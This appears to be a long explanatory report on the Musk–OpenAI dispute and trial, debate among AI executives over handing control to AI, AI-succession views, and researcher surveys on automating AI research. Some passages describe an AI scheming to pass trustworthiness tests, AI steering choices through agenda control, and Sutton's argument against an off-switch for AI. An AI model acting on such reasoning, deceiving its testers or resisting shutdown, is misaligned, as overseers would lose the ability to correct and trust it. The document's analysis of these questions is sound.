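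Musk answered the same afternoon, "Guys, I've had enough." He said they could do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, but he would stop funding it until they made a firm commitment to stay. Otherwise, he said, he was "just being a fool" who was paying for them to create a start-up. He didn't reply to the point about dictatorship. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

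Musk left the board in 2018. According to OpenAI, he had wanted either full control or a merger with Tesla, his car company, and he said as he left that Google needed a serious competitor. Judging by the emails, he had reason to resent having supplied much of the money for a company that others would now run, and his partners had good reason to fear what he might do with it.

### What the founders said under oath

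Altman testified on May 12, 2026, that Musk's demand for complete control had made him "extremely uncomfortable". According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but wouldn't sign a contract saying so. The other founders asked what would happen to his control when he died. Altman recalled Musk saying "something like" he hadn't thought about it a ton, but maybe he should pass it to his children.

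Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* summarises this as Musk wanting control to pass to his children, which is firmer than the words Altman quoted. If Altman remembers correctly, Musk gave an offhand answer to a question he hadn't considered. That may be more worrying than a plan, because he was insisting on control of what he thought might be the most powerful technology in history and had barely thought about who would control it after him.

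Brockman recalled a meeting at which Musk first seemed open to Altman being chief executive, but in the end "he said people needed to know he was in charge". Almost the same reason appears in the 2017 email, so Brockman didn't invent it for the trial. But he signed that email, so it isn't independent of his testimony.

Ruwitch reports Altman's testimony that the co-founders felt no single person should control AGI. The email supports this, at least for Sutskever and Brockman. But Altman also told the jury that Musk's proposed equity split undervalued the others' work, and that he wanted to stand up for them. The co-founders had both a principled and a financial reason to give Musk less, so their opposition to him can't show which mattered more. Musk thought his share should reflect his funding. He had given about $38 million of the $1 billion he originally pledged.

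While cross-examining Musk, Savitt implied that his fears about safety seemed to sharpen whenever someone else was in charge, according to Axios. Musk had testified that AI could end up "killing us all" unless the people in charge of it had no interest in profit. He then acknowledged that xAI, the laboratory he launched in 2023, is a for-profit company. Asked why he hadn't made it a charity, he said for-profit companies can be good for society. With the jury out of the room, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told Musk's lawyers it was "ironic" that he was creating a company in the same field despite these risks.

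In May 2023, as xAI was getting started, Musk wrote an email about Twitter's finances that comes from a separate case, *Schobinger v. Twitter*. He called the purchase of GPUs, the chips that train AI, "necessary" and said that xAI would be responsible for paying for them. He also expected Twitter to benefit greatly from xAI's work. He didn't mention danger, but he had little reason to in an email about unpaid bills.

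Altman's position was awkward as well. Bloomberg Government reports that his only stake in OpenAI is an indirect one through Y Combinator. Musk's lawyers pointed to OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman has a stake, including the chip start-up Cerebras. Sutskever and Brockman had raised a similar conflict of interest with Musk in 2017, involving Tesla. They expected Musk to make the purchase through Tesla if OpenAI decided to buy Cerebras, and Tesla had a duty to its shareholders rather than to OpenAI's mission.

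### The verdict and Musk's plan to appeal

On May 18, 2026, the nine jurors deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that she said there was so much evidence for the finding that she had been prepared to dismiss the claims "on the spot".

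The jurors answered only the questions about the time limit, not whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk called the result a technicality and announced an appeal (The Decoder, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality*, 2026). His lawyer, Steven Molo, said that there had been "no finding on breach of charitable trust" (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*). He is right, but the jury didn't confirm Musk's story either. The verdict doesn't show whether Musk's account of Page or Altman's account of Musk is true.

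Musk couldn't appeal immediately because other parts of the case were still open. On May 19 he asked the judge for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. Months later she hadn't granted one and he hadn't filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary. Musk and xAI are still pursuing claims that OpenAI and Microsoft restricted competition, partly by discouraging OpenAI's investors from funding rivals. OpenAI has countersued for unfair competition, and the judge has appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute.

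### "God in a box"

Musk's lawsuit mostly revealed private material from OpenAI, but a slide about Anthropic has also surfaced in litigation. *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that this "product vision" slide, from several years ago, summed up Anthropic's "vision for a better world" as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mills doesn't identify the case, the slide's author or its exact date.

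The phrase is hard to interpret. In discussions of AI safety, a "boxed" AI is one that its builders have cut off from the outside world. A god confined this way is somebody's prisoner, which conflicts with the idea that it rules a utopia and has taken over humanity's decisions. If the confinement works, whoever controls the AI is the real ruler, and Sutskever and Brockman's worry about dictatorship applies to that person. If it fails, people have lost control. An employee could have written the slide as a serious ambition, a joke or a way to start an argument.

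Anthropic's published responses address Mills' wider report that many of its staff favour giving some authority to superintelligent AI, but they don't explain the slide. A spokesperson told Mills that chief executive Dario Amodei has often advocated human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants to surrender human free will, and said he has consistently argued for governing AI through legitimate democratic processes. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* quotes his reply and objects that nobody voted on whether to build the technology. Without an author or context, the slide is weak evidence of what Anthropic's founders believed, and much weaker than an email that two founders signed.

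### Fear of AI and fear of its owner

The founders feared that AI might kill people and that the wrong person might own it. These fears should lead to different behaviour. Someone who thinks AI is about equally dangerous whoever builds it should want everyone to stop, and has little to gain by becoming another builder, while someone who mainly fears a particular owner should try to build it first.

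The emails suggest that the founders worried more about who would own AI than about whether it would be safe. Altman raised the idea of stopping AI in 2015 and dropped it in the next line. Sutskever and Brockman wrote at length in 2017 about who could become a dictator, and mentioned AI safety only as an example of other people's complacency. Musk had both worries about Google. He said that Page didn't care whether humans survived, and he feared that Hassabis would rule over them.

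The choice of evidence exaggerates this pattern, though. People founding a company or dividing up control of it naturally write about ownership. At the trial, Gonzalez Rogers warned the lawyers that they weren't there to examine AI's safety risks, and she limited what an expert witness for Musk could say. A founder could have worried a lot about extinction even if little of that worry appears in the court file.

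The fear led the founders to propose limits on what the owners could take or decide. Altman wanted a nonprofit to hold the technology and promised to support regulation, and Sutskever and Brockman offered to give up their equity and make themselves "easily firable". None of the founders proposed building more slowly. Musk's other answers to the danger also involved building technology. He told the jury that Neuralink, his brain-chip company, was meant to make AI safer by joining it with humans, and he called his rocket company SpaceX "life insurance for life as we know it".

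OpenAI's founders started it because they feared Google, and Musk started xAI after falling out with OpenAI. Commercial ambition is enough to explain xAI, but Musk's stated fears didn't stop him from competing. Competition then weakened one of OpenAI's original restraints, its nonprofit structure. The founders had chosen that structure partly to be unlike Google, and at the trial OpenAI's lawyers defended its restructuring as necessary to compete with Google DeepMind. According to Molo, the nonprofit now owns about a quarter of the for-profit business.

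Whether the extra competitors made the world safer depends on whether an AGI dictatorship or loss of control is the greater danger. They have made it harder for one company to dominate, so Altman's 2015 plan has partly worked as a defense against dictatorship. In June 2026 Gonzalez Rogers doubted Musk's remaining competition claims because of the "fierce competition" in AI, according to Mondaq. But more rivals usually increase the risk of losing control, as they do in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, testified for Musk's side, at $5,000 an hour, that the "winner take all" struggle over AI was threatening humanity, a criticism that applies to Musk as much as to Altman.

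A founder who sincerely believes that no single person should control AGI ought to accept limits on himself as well as on his rivals. Sutskever and Brockman offered to when they had little to lose. If Altman is telling the truth, Musk wouldn't put his promise in writing. Altman's board tried to enforce a limit on him in 2023 by removing him over what former members described as a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and resistance to oversight. His employees protested, and he returned five days later.

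## What founders say in public about ceding control to AI

The emails between OpenAI's founders are mostly about which person should control superintelligence. In the autumn of 2026, people who run AI companies argued in public about whether any person should, although almost all of them said yes.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, leads a small team at OpenAI that studies how AI could change the balance of power. In a lecture at Harvard on October 22, he attacked what he called the industry's "silent consensus", the belief that machines will inevitably replace people as the driving force in society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports him saying that people agree on this because they think it will happen, not because they think it is good.

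In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay adapted from the lecture, Ball explains how people could cede control to AI without anyone wanting to. Once human managers only slow a company down, he argues, competition pushes its owners to leave everything to AI. If that happened throughout the economy, people would lose control of global commerce. *Gradual Disempowerment* makes a similar argument. Ball was giving his own views, not necessarily OpenAI's.

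Altman took a similar position at the *New York Times* DealBook Summit in November, where he called gradually handing society's future to AI a "terrible idea", as Castro reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* adds that he wanted companies to guard against accidental transfers of control as well as intentional ones. He had sounded much calmer at the same event in December 2024. Asked about existential threats from superintelligence, he said he had faith that researchers would figure out how to avoid them, though he admitted to being "a little bit too optimistic by nature", according to Morrow's *Sam Altman, AI’s biggest star, sure hopes someone figures out how not to destroy humanity* (2024).

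On November 22, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in a long post on X that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", as quoted by TheWrap. He also found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee had just claimed to have used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics, but that nobody had checked the proof.

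If Wang is right on both points, nobody should build a superintelligence that powerful, though he didn't quite say so. He criticised the "lazy" assumption that superintelligence is inevitable and asked the industry to leave its "default path", but Meta still plans to build superintelligence and give it to everyone.

On November 25, Mills reported for Axios that rival executives were pushing back against a view common inside Anthropic. People familiar with the company's internal discussions told her that some employees think humanity will hand over authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should, if it can do so safely.

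Amodei replied the same day in a post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reprints in full. He called turning over governance to AI "a terrible idea". He wrote that advocates of autocracy have promised faster and better decisions for thousands of years, and that the case against them "applies word for word against governance by AI". He distinguished governing people from automating tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. His view on automating tasks was mixed, and he thought other AI companies mostly shared it. He accused some unnamed chief executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they repeat slogans about human control while selling much the same products as everyone else.

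Musk replied "Interesting", according to BOL News' *Anthropic chief rejects giving AI control over human lives*. He has said for more than a decade that humans will be "like pet Labradors" once superintelligence arrives, and had recently repeated it. The comparison suggests that people might live well but wouldn't make the major decisions. NDTV Profit treats the remark as a warning, not an endorsement, which seems right, since Musk also wants to connect brains to computers so that people can keep up.

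### Who quoted whom fairly

Amodei and Mills can both be right. He denied that he wants to "surrender human free will", a phrase from her headline. He didn't deny the weaker claim that opens her article, that people at Anthropic want humanity to give up "some decision-making power".

Mills was less careful when she summarised Amodei's own views. In November 2024 he predicted that AI systems "will be the PIs", the principal investigators who run scientific laboratories. Mills reported this as a statement that AI "should oversee research". That turns a prediction into a recommendation, and much of this dispute is about the difference between the two.

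Mills also cited "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei's 2024 essay about what could go right with AI. In the disputed passage, AI systems run the economy and distribute resources to people according to what the systems judge worth rewarding. Mills quoted it fairly, calling it "one possible future economy" and mentioning that the AI's judgement could derive from human values. But Amodei was speculating about a world in which human labour has lost its value, and this was hardly a plan. He offered the idea as one of several, alongside a universal basic income, and warned that all of them had plenty of possible problems.

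Mills's best evidence comes from a *New York Times* interview in February 2026, in which Amodei recommended ceding control where lives or safety are at stake, saying "we really want to turn it over" to AI. This fits his later distinction between tasks and government if he meant driving and surgery, but the distinction looks weak if he also meant power grids or missile warnings. Mills did tell her readers that he sees "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people make worse decisions than AI.

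In his defence, Amodei fairly quoted a part of "Machines of Loving Grace" about AI helping citizens to find common ground. He could have added that the same essay says he isn't suggesting that AI replace judges. He also cited "The Adolescence of Technology", his 2026 essay on the dangers of AI, which warns against tyrants who use AI and against AI companies that seize power. He argued that this warning implicitly covers a company that seizes power and gives it to an AI. That's true, but voters could agree to a handover without anyone seizing power, so the passage doesn't answer the people Mills was describing, though Amodei's post of November 25 does.

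Obsolete attributes the old Anthropic slide about a "utopia ruled by god in a box" to Jared Kaplan, one of the company's co-founders. The phrase appears in brackets in a question about Anthropic's vision for the next 5, 10 and 15 years. Kaplan may have been joking, but Anthropic can't dismiss the slide as a junior employee's work.

Mills quoted Ball accurately, but in a story about Anthropic. Ball's "silent consensus" covers the whole industry, which would include people at OpenAI.

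Amodei's complaint about his rivals is mostly fair too. Wang could point out that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months, but the delay didn't change the kind of product Meta was building. Altman had said in February that he ultimately wants to hand the leadership of OpenAI to an AI, according to Agarwal's *Sam Altman chalks up unusual succession plan for ChatGPT parent OpenAI* (2026). This is consistent with his calling a handover of society a terrible idea only if he draws the same distinction Amodei was defending, between running something and governing people.

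### The case for handover

No executive in this dispute defended handing control to AI, but the blogger Scott Alexander did in *Against Against Handover*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He thinks people should put their own interests first, but that AI systems in control might serve those interests better than human leaders do. He distinguishes this from wanting AI to take over at humanity's expense, which he considers very bad.

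Mills reports that supporters of handover often begin with cars. If human drivers kill 40,000 people a year in some country and AI drivers would kill 8,000, letting people drive leads to 32,000 more deaths a year. If AI also becomes better than doctors at diagnosis and better than officials at preparing for floods, keeping people in charge of hospitals and flood defences leads to more deaths as well. Supporters say that at some point, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical.

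Alexander applies this to government. He sees the state as a provider of public order, coordination and redistribution. If robots can collect the rubbish better than people, he sees no reason why they shouldn't also write the laws. He imagines a presidential election in 2028 between four human politicians and a perfectly aligned Claude 10, which can't lie, wants nothing for itself and agrees with you more than the others do. He argues that if you vote for one of the humans, you are choosing worse government, which will make people poorer or cause them to die sooner.

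Alexander's second argument is about tyranny. Like Chan and colleagues, he worries that a would-be dictator with AI would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers and workers. Ball shares the worry in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), where he warns that people could lose their power even if they keep voting. Ball wants human institutions to stay in charge, but Alexander doubts that any human arrangement would be safe once the soldiers are machines. A president who commanded them could stage a coup, and if three officials had to approve every order, those three could stage one together. Alexander suggests that AI soldiers should be loyal to democracy itself rather than to any person or group. That would have given OpenAI's founders less to fight over in 2017, when they worried about which of them might become a dictator.

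That would already be a way of ceding control to AI, because the constitution would depend on what the machines value. But someone who distrusts powerful people could favour it, and those who want "humans in control" without saying which humans should answer Alexander.

In a *New York Times* column that appeared in Bulgarian as *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога*, Ezra Klein tests the bargain of ceding control to AI by putting China in AI's place. He asks Americans to imagine a button that would make China so advanced that they could barely follow what it was doing. In return, Americans would become richer than ever, with new medicines, cheap energy and no need to work, but they could never take their power back.

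Nobody knows how many would press it, but anyone who hesitates must value something besides the services a government provides.

Alexander thinks resistance to rule by AI comes from a nationalist wish to have one of your own people in charge. But an American who doesn't dislike China could still refuse the button because she worries that whoever holds the power could change the terms later, when she could do nothing about it.

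### Reversibility, proof and consent

How much risk a handover to AI is worth depends on whether people can undo it. Suppose a good AI government would make each year 1 point better than human government does, and a bad one would make each year 10 points worse. If voters can remove a bad one after a year, then over 50 years they would gain 50 points or lose 10, and the handover is worth trying if the chance of a bad one is below 83%. If nobody can ever remove it, they would gain 50 points or lose 500, and the chance of a bad one would have to be below about 9%.

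Alexander's President Claude would have to win an election, and voters could presumably remove it at the next one, which makes the idea less alarming than it sounds. But in his scheme, the soldiers who enforce the result are also AI. He says this isn't fundamentally different from relying on human soldiers, "just more final". That finality is most of the problem, because a million copies of one model would probably all make the same mistake, while human soldiers can change their minds individually, and some have refused to fire on crowds.

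People would also need to know that the AI was good before they handed over control, and tests may not show this. An AI that secretly wanted power would have good reason to behave well while people could still switch it off. Suppose experts are 90% sure that an AI is trustworthy, and that a trustworthy AI would pass their test 99% of the time and a scheming one 95% of the time. If the AI passes, their confidence should rise only to 90.4%. Alexander's boldest proposal is to let a godlike AI arrange the world as it sees fit once people have satisfied themselves that it is aligned. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), Teslo reasonably asks how they could ever determine that. Using other AI systems as inspectors raises the same problem because, as Amodei says of alignment research, people may not be able to trust the AI's work.

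Self-driving cars are a misleading guide to AI in government, because "better" is harder to define for governing than for driving. Deaths per mile are easy to count, and nearly everyone wants fewer of them. But no such count can settle whether a country should have higher taxes or more immigration, because people disagree about what they want. This is a good reason to take Amodei's distinction seriously.

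Amodei's own objection is about legitimacy. He thinks people should never give up self-determination for efficiency, even if the AI would do the job well. Alexander could answer that a fair election and a constitutional amendment would make President Claude as legitimate as any other president. That answer works only if later voters can dismiss the president, because people born after a permanent handover would never get a vote. Obsolete distinguishes individuals who hand over particular decisions from a few technologists who make the choice for everyone, permanently.

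But Amodei's democratic process doesn't exist yet. In a CBS interview in September 2026, he said he was willing to give up the technology to "the right combination of governments", then softened this to oversight or joint governance, and said it would take years to arrange. As Obsolete points out, he also thinks AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2027. If he's right about both, Anthropic could have such an AI well before any legitimate body is ready to govern it. When an interviewer asked him in 2025 who had elected him and Altman, he said nobody had, according to tportal's *Amodei proziva Big Tech, LeCun optužuje za manipulaciju, a AI modeli već ucjenjuju*.

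### How small delegations add up

Amodei's distinction works only if people can automate thousands of tasks without giving up government. Benjamin Boudreaux and Alvin Moon of the research organisation RAND have modelled how people might fail to do this. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Boudreaux describes three ways for people to lose their say. Organisations can automate them out of a decision, AI systems can in effect become voting members of the group that decides, or an AI without a vote can choose which options people see. Boudreaux calls the third way agenda control, and it is harder to notice than the other two.

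Suppose a transport minister has 200 possible routes for a railway. Her AI adviser rejects 197 and shows her the other three, and she picks one. She made the decision and can honestly say that a human is in charge, but if the best route for her voters was among the 197, she never had the chance to choose it. If the same adviser, which no one elected, also drafts the budget and ranks the candidates for her staff, it has more influence over the ministry than she does.

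Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how broad the AI's authority is. The override rate is hard to interpret by itself. If a minister rejects 20% of the AI's recommendations one year and 1% the next, the AI may have improved, or she may have stopped reading them. One could test this by slipping in some bad recommendations and seeing whether she catches them.

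Building AI is the task that fits Amodei's scheme worst. It's engineering, like writing software, but an AI that designs its own successor also helps to decide what every later system will value. Amodei accepts this, and wrote that he doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision. He also wrote that society may want limits on the process, but didn't say what they should be. According to BOL News, Anthropic told investors in the filing for its share offering that each version of Claude directly speeds up the development of the next.

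Some sceptics think all this exaggerates what AI will do to institutions. AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, that its economic effects will take decades, and that more and more human work will consist of controlling it. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), doubt that even human-level AI would make a bureaucracy without humans possible. History supports the sceptics, because large organisations usually take years to reorganise around a new technology. But Ball's argument requires only that firms which leave more to AI take business from firms which leave less, not that any organisation remove its people. Slow adoption would delay that shift without preventing it.

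The same sceptics are right that none of this is inevitable. Teslo describes an employee of a large AI laboratory who expects a hopefully benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He said he didn't prefer this outcome but saw no other option, because people could no longer stop superintelligence. This belief is comfortable for him because it implies that he isn't responsible for helping to build it.

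### AI succession

Supporters of handover want AI to look after people, while supporters of AI succession would accept a future without people. The roboticist Hans Moravec set out the classic version of succession in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He expected intelligent machines to become humanity's descendants, inheriting its culture instead of its genes, and he thought people could be proud of them and fade away as elderly parents do.

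Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner whose research helped to create modern AI, defended AI succession in a 2023 talk. In a later interview, he argued that humanity has no single authority that could make everyone act together, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power. Each claim is plausible, but together they show at most that succession will happen, not that people should welcome it.

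Sutton argues that ceding control to AI would be good by comparing AI to children. He asked whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing, according to Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, which draws on a *Wall Street Journal* essay by David A. Price. Sutton also said he thought replacing humans "would be OK" if they really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be.

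The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella wants AI developers to aim for a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that people would prefer that it decide the future. He thinks it would have to be conscious and able to keep creating new kinds of value.

All three draw on an argument that is hard to dismiss. Most people think a life matters because of what it contains, such as love, curiosity and pleasure, and not because it is made of cells. If a machine could have far more of these than any human, it seems arbitrary to value it less. And in a few million years, humanity will have evolved into something else or died out anyway.

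That gives people a reason to treat such a machine well, but not to die for it. Parents don't usually have to disappear for their children to flourish, and the universe has room for both. Sutton's comparison also assumes that developers have to build something with a will of its own, as a child has. Yoshua Bengio, another Turing Award winner, has proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without having goals. If it worked, people could get much of the benefit of advanced AI without creating a system that might resist being shut down.

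Nobody knows how to tell whether an AI is conscious. If humanity made way for successors that felt nothing, the universe would lose everything that succession was meant to increase. Consciousness alone wouldn't be enough, because a conscious machine could be brilliant and still care only about something that people find pointless. Faggella's standard rules out both cases, but checking whether an AI meets it would be even harder than checking whether an AI can be trusted to govern.

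Sutton can consent to his own replacement, but he can't consent on behalf of eight billion other people, most of whom have never heard of the idea and would be horrified by it.

Very few people defend succession under their own names. Moravec, Sutton and Faggella do, and none of them runs a frontier laboratory. Larry Page probably belongs with them. Landymore notes that in the 2017 book *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark recalled Page saying at Musk's 2015 birthday party that digital life was the natural next step in cosmic evolution. The book came out years before Musk sued OpenAI, so it supports the gist of Musk's testimony.

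Other people on the usual lists may not belong there. Musk has called the spread of superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader", and Teslo concludes that he has come to accept succession. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then gives way to a larger one. Altman also used the phrase "biological bootloader" in 2017, but Wisdom of Crowds' *Remainder Humanism* quotes him as offering a choice between fading away and merging with the machines. When an interviewer asked the investor Peter Thiel whether the human race should survive, he hesitated for several seconds, then said yes.

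Jaron Lanier, a virtual-reality pioneer and critic of Silicon Valley, told Price that few people believe in succession but that those who do hold very influential positions. He may know, since he has spent decades among them, but he didn't name them, so outsiders can't check his claim.

### Whether the warnings are marketing

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Albergotti, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, 2025). The next month Yann LeCun, who was about to leave as Meta's chief AI scientist, similarly accused Anthropic of frightening politicians into restricting open models, which anyone can download and run, tportal reports. Meta had released many such models, so it had an interest in the matter too.

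The accusation makes economic sense. Suppose a safety law costs every developer $50 million a year. Anthropic could easily afford this, while a start-up with $20 million in the bank would have to close. Frightening claims can also impress investors, because saying a product might overpower humanity implies that it is highly capable. A company known for caution can also win customers who are nervous about AI. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* describes safety and transparency as the centre of Anthropic's brand.

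But founders who stir up fear of AI risk provoking a ban, which would hurt the large laboratories most. Mills reports that some AI leaders are privately frustrated by talk of handing over decisions to AI, because they think it feeds a public backlash. After Wang's post, the Arizona congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to Giella.

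A company would therefore profit most from moderate fear, enough to make customers want a careful laboratory but not enough to make voters shut it down. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger thezvi complains that Amodei's essay encourages roughly this level of fear. He thinks Amodei tells readers that AI might kill everyone, then warns them against taking that risk too seriously or asking for anything too costly. This version of the marketing charge is more plausible than Sacks's, but someone who sincerely put the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 25% might write the same essay.

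Dismissing the danger can be just as profitable. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in August 2026 that he was surprised AI developers' talk was so "filled with doom", and that the best path was to deliver superintelligence to everyone. That path fits Meta's business, which is delivering products to everyone. Nadella and Pichai have also sounded less worried than Amodei or Musk, and Microsoft and Google have had no trouble selling AI. So a company doesn't need to predict disaster to find customers, though a smaller one known for safety may gain more from doing so.

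Warnings about a competitor deserve the most suspicion. The day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, Altman said at DealBook that he didn't know whether its approach was safe, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. He was answering an interviewer's question, and he added that Anthropic didn't really know what OpenAI was doing either. Rejecting handover also lost neither his company nor Wang's a sale, and it made both look better than a rival whose staff had apparently been thinking aloud about it.

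The fear of losing control to machines is much older than the AI industry. Alan Turing said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Neither man had an AI company. Altman warned about superhuman AI in early 2015, months before he helped to found OpenAI, but he was already looking for a way into AI by that May, so his warning is weaker evidence than Turing's. Amodei co-wrote a paper on preventing AI accidents in 2016, while he worked at Google and five years before Anthropic existed.

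People who have spoken to the staff of these companies tend to think the staff mean it. Albergotti, who has covered technology companies for years, judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". Teslo reached the same conclusion within weeks of moving to San Francisco. Neither can be certain, but it would be strange for employees to keep up an advertising campaign in private conversation, especially one whose message is that their employer is helping to end human self-government.

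Anthropic can be sincere about the danger of AI and still profit from the fear of it. The commentator Liron Shapira, whom Albergotti quotes, thinks the employees' concern is genuine and that this makes the company hypocritical, because its example lets everyone else feel that building AI must be all right. Amodei answered the charge of safety theatre by saying that some of his claims can be verified now and others will depend on the future.

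Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in 2026, warned that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He no longer had a product to promote when he said this. Klein describes Coxon's appearance on *The Daily Show*. When the host, Jon Stewart, made fun of the utopia that AI companies promise, Coxon interrupted to say he believed in it.

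## What AI researchers expect for their own work

Coxon claimed to speak for his former colleagues, but he had just resigned and most of them had stayed. Other researchers have described their expectations in interviews and surveys, usually anonymously. Researchers are a good group to test for motivated reasoning, because those with little stock have more to lose from automation than the founders do. If people avoid beliefs that threaten them, staff at the frontier labs should be slow to accept that AI will do their jobs.

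### Interviews with 25 researchers

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) report the most detailed interviews on what AI researchers expect for their own work in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 researchers to talk about AI that does AI research, and 25 agreed. Seven worked at frontier laboratories and four used to. Nine were academics, from PhD students to professors, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The anonymous interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each.

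Twenty of the 25 researchers named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen expected it to happen in roughly the same order. AI would first make programmers faster, then take over parts of a project while people chose the direction, and finally run the whole research cycle. One professor thought that at this last stage "the human will become the bottleneck" and companies would do everything they could to remove people.

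Participants worried mostly about the world rather than themselves. In 18 transcripts, Field and colleagues found the concern that automated research would worsen every other danger from AI, and in 17, the concern that regulators and the public couldn't adapt in time. Concern about people losing their jobs or their relevance appears in only six transcripts. The concern that whoever automates research first could gain lasting power over everyone else also appears in six, although the paper's abstract lists it among the most frequent.

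The same professor made the bluntest remark about researchers' own prospects, saying that companies wouldn't need so many researchers and that "you become irrelevant". The professor works at a university in China and had less reason to say this than a laboratory employee would.

The interviewers asked about risks from AI but did not ask what participants expected to happen to their own jobs. Someone who has just been asked what could go wrong for the world might not think to mention her own redundancy, even if she expects it, so the figure of six out of 25 is not necessarily a sign of denial.

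Fifteen participants distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. This belief would be comforting for a researcher, since senior researchers earn their reputations mainly through their ideas, but the participants also gave arguments for it. One PhD student argued that most ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, that experts with decades of experience struggle to tell which is which, and that models tend to learn what is typical in their data instead of what is exceptional. Two others thought AI could easily produce plenty of ideas but would struggle to weed out the bad ones. Anthropic's later test of research judgement partly supports these views, since Claude usually improved on a researcher's bad choices but seldom on the good ones.

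According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to keep AI systems that could speed up research increasingly to themselves. In the main text, only ten of the 20 people who answered clearly expected laboratories to keep these systems internal, while four expected laboratories to release them and six thought it would depend. The abstract's figure may include people who expect a company to sell a weaker version and keep the best one for itself.

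The most common reason for keeping a system internal was that selling it would help competitors. Another was that computing power is scarce. A former laboratory researcher guessed that $100,000 of computing might buy as much research as $1 million in salaries. At that price, a company would do better to run more AI systems that do research than to hire people or rent the computers to customers. But a start-up founder said laboratories need to raise "another $20 billion every year" and have to show investors growing revenue, which is hard to do with a secret model.

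These figures are weak evidence of how many AI researchers hold each view, because Field and colleagues didn't pick people at random. They found seven participants through papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, eight through academic workshops, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts. Some of those contacts came from the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, which trains AI safety researchers and funded the study. People who worry about a subject may also be more willing to spend an hour discussing it. For example, if the 182 people invited were evenly split on whether automated research is among the most severe risks, acceptance rates of 22% in the worried half and 5.5% in the other half would have produced 20 worried participants and five others.

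The interviewers asked participants to suggest people who disagreed with them, which should have broadened the range of views. But Field identified the themes alone, so we don't know whether a second reader would have counted 17 transcripts or 12. Claude sorted the transcripts for some categories, including whether participants expected internal use. Krueger, the project's senior academic, is also chief executive of Evitable, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

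The interviews are more useful for comparing views across workplaces. Every participant from a frontier laboratory said that people at work regularly discussed AI improving itself, and that their employer encouraged this. Most of them saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvements. Academics more often saw major obstacles, and most of the participants who had little concern about the risks were academics. Only two of the 25 participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

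### Surveys of thousands of researchers

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed a much larger and more systematic sample. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, it wrote to researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, keeping most of the questions the same. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. The latest survey dates from December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish it until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and about 10% of recipients replied, leaving 1,580 respondents after it removed those it had invited by mistake.

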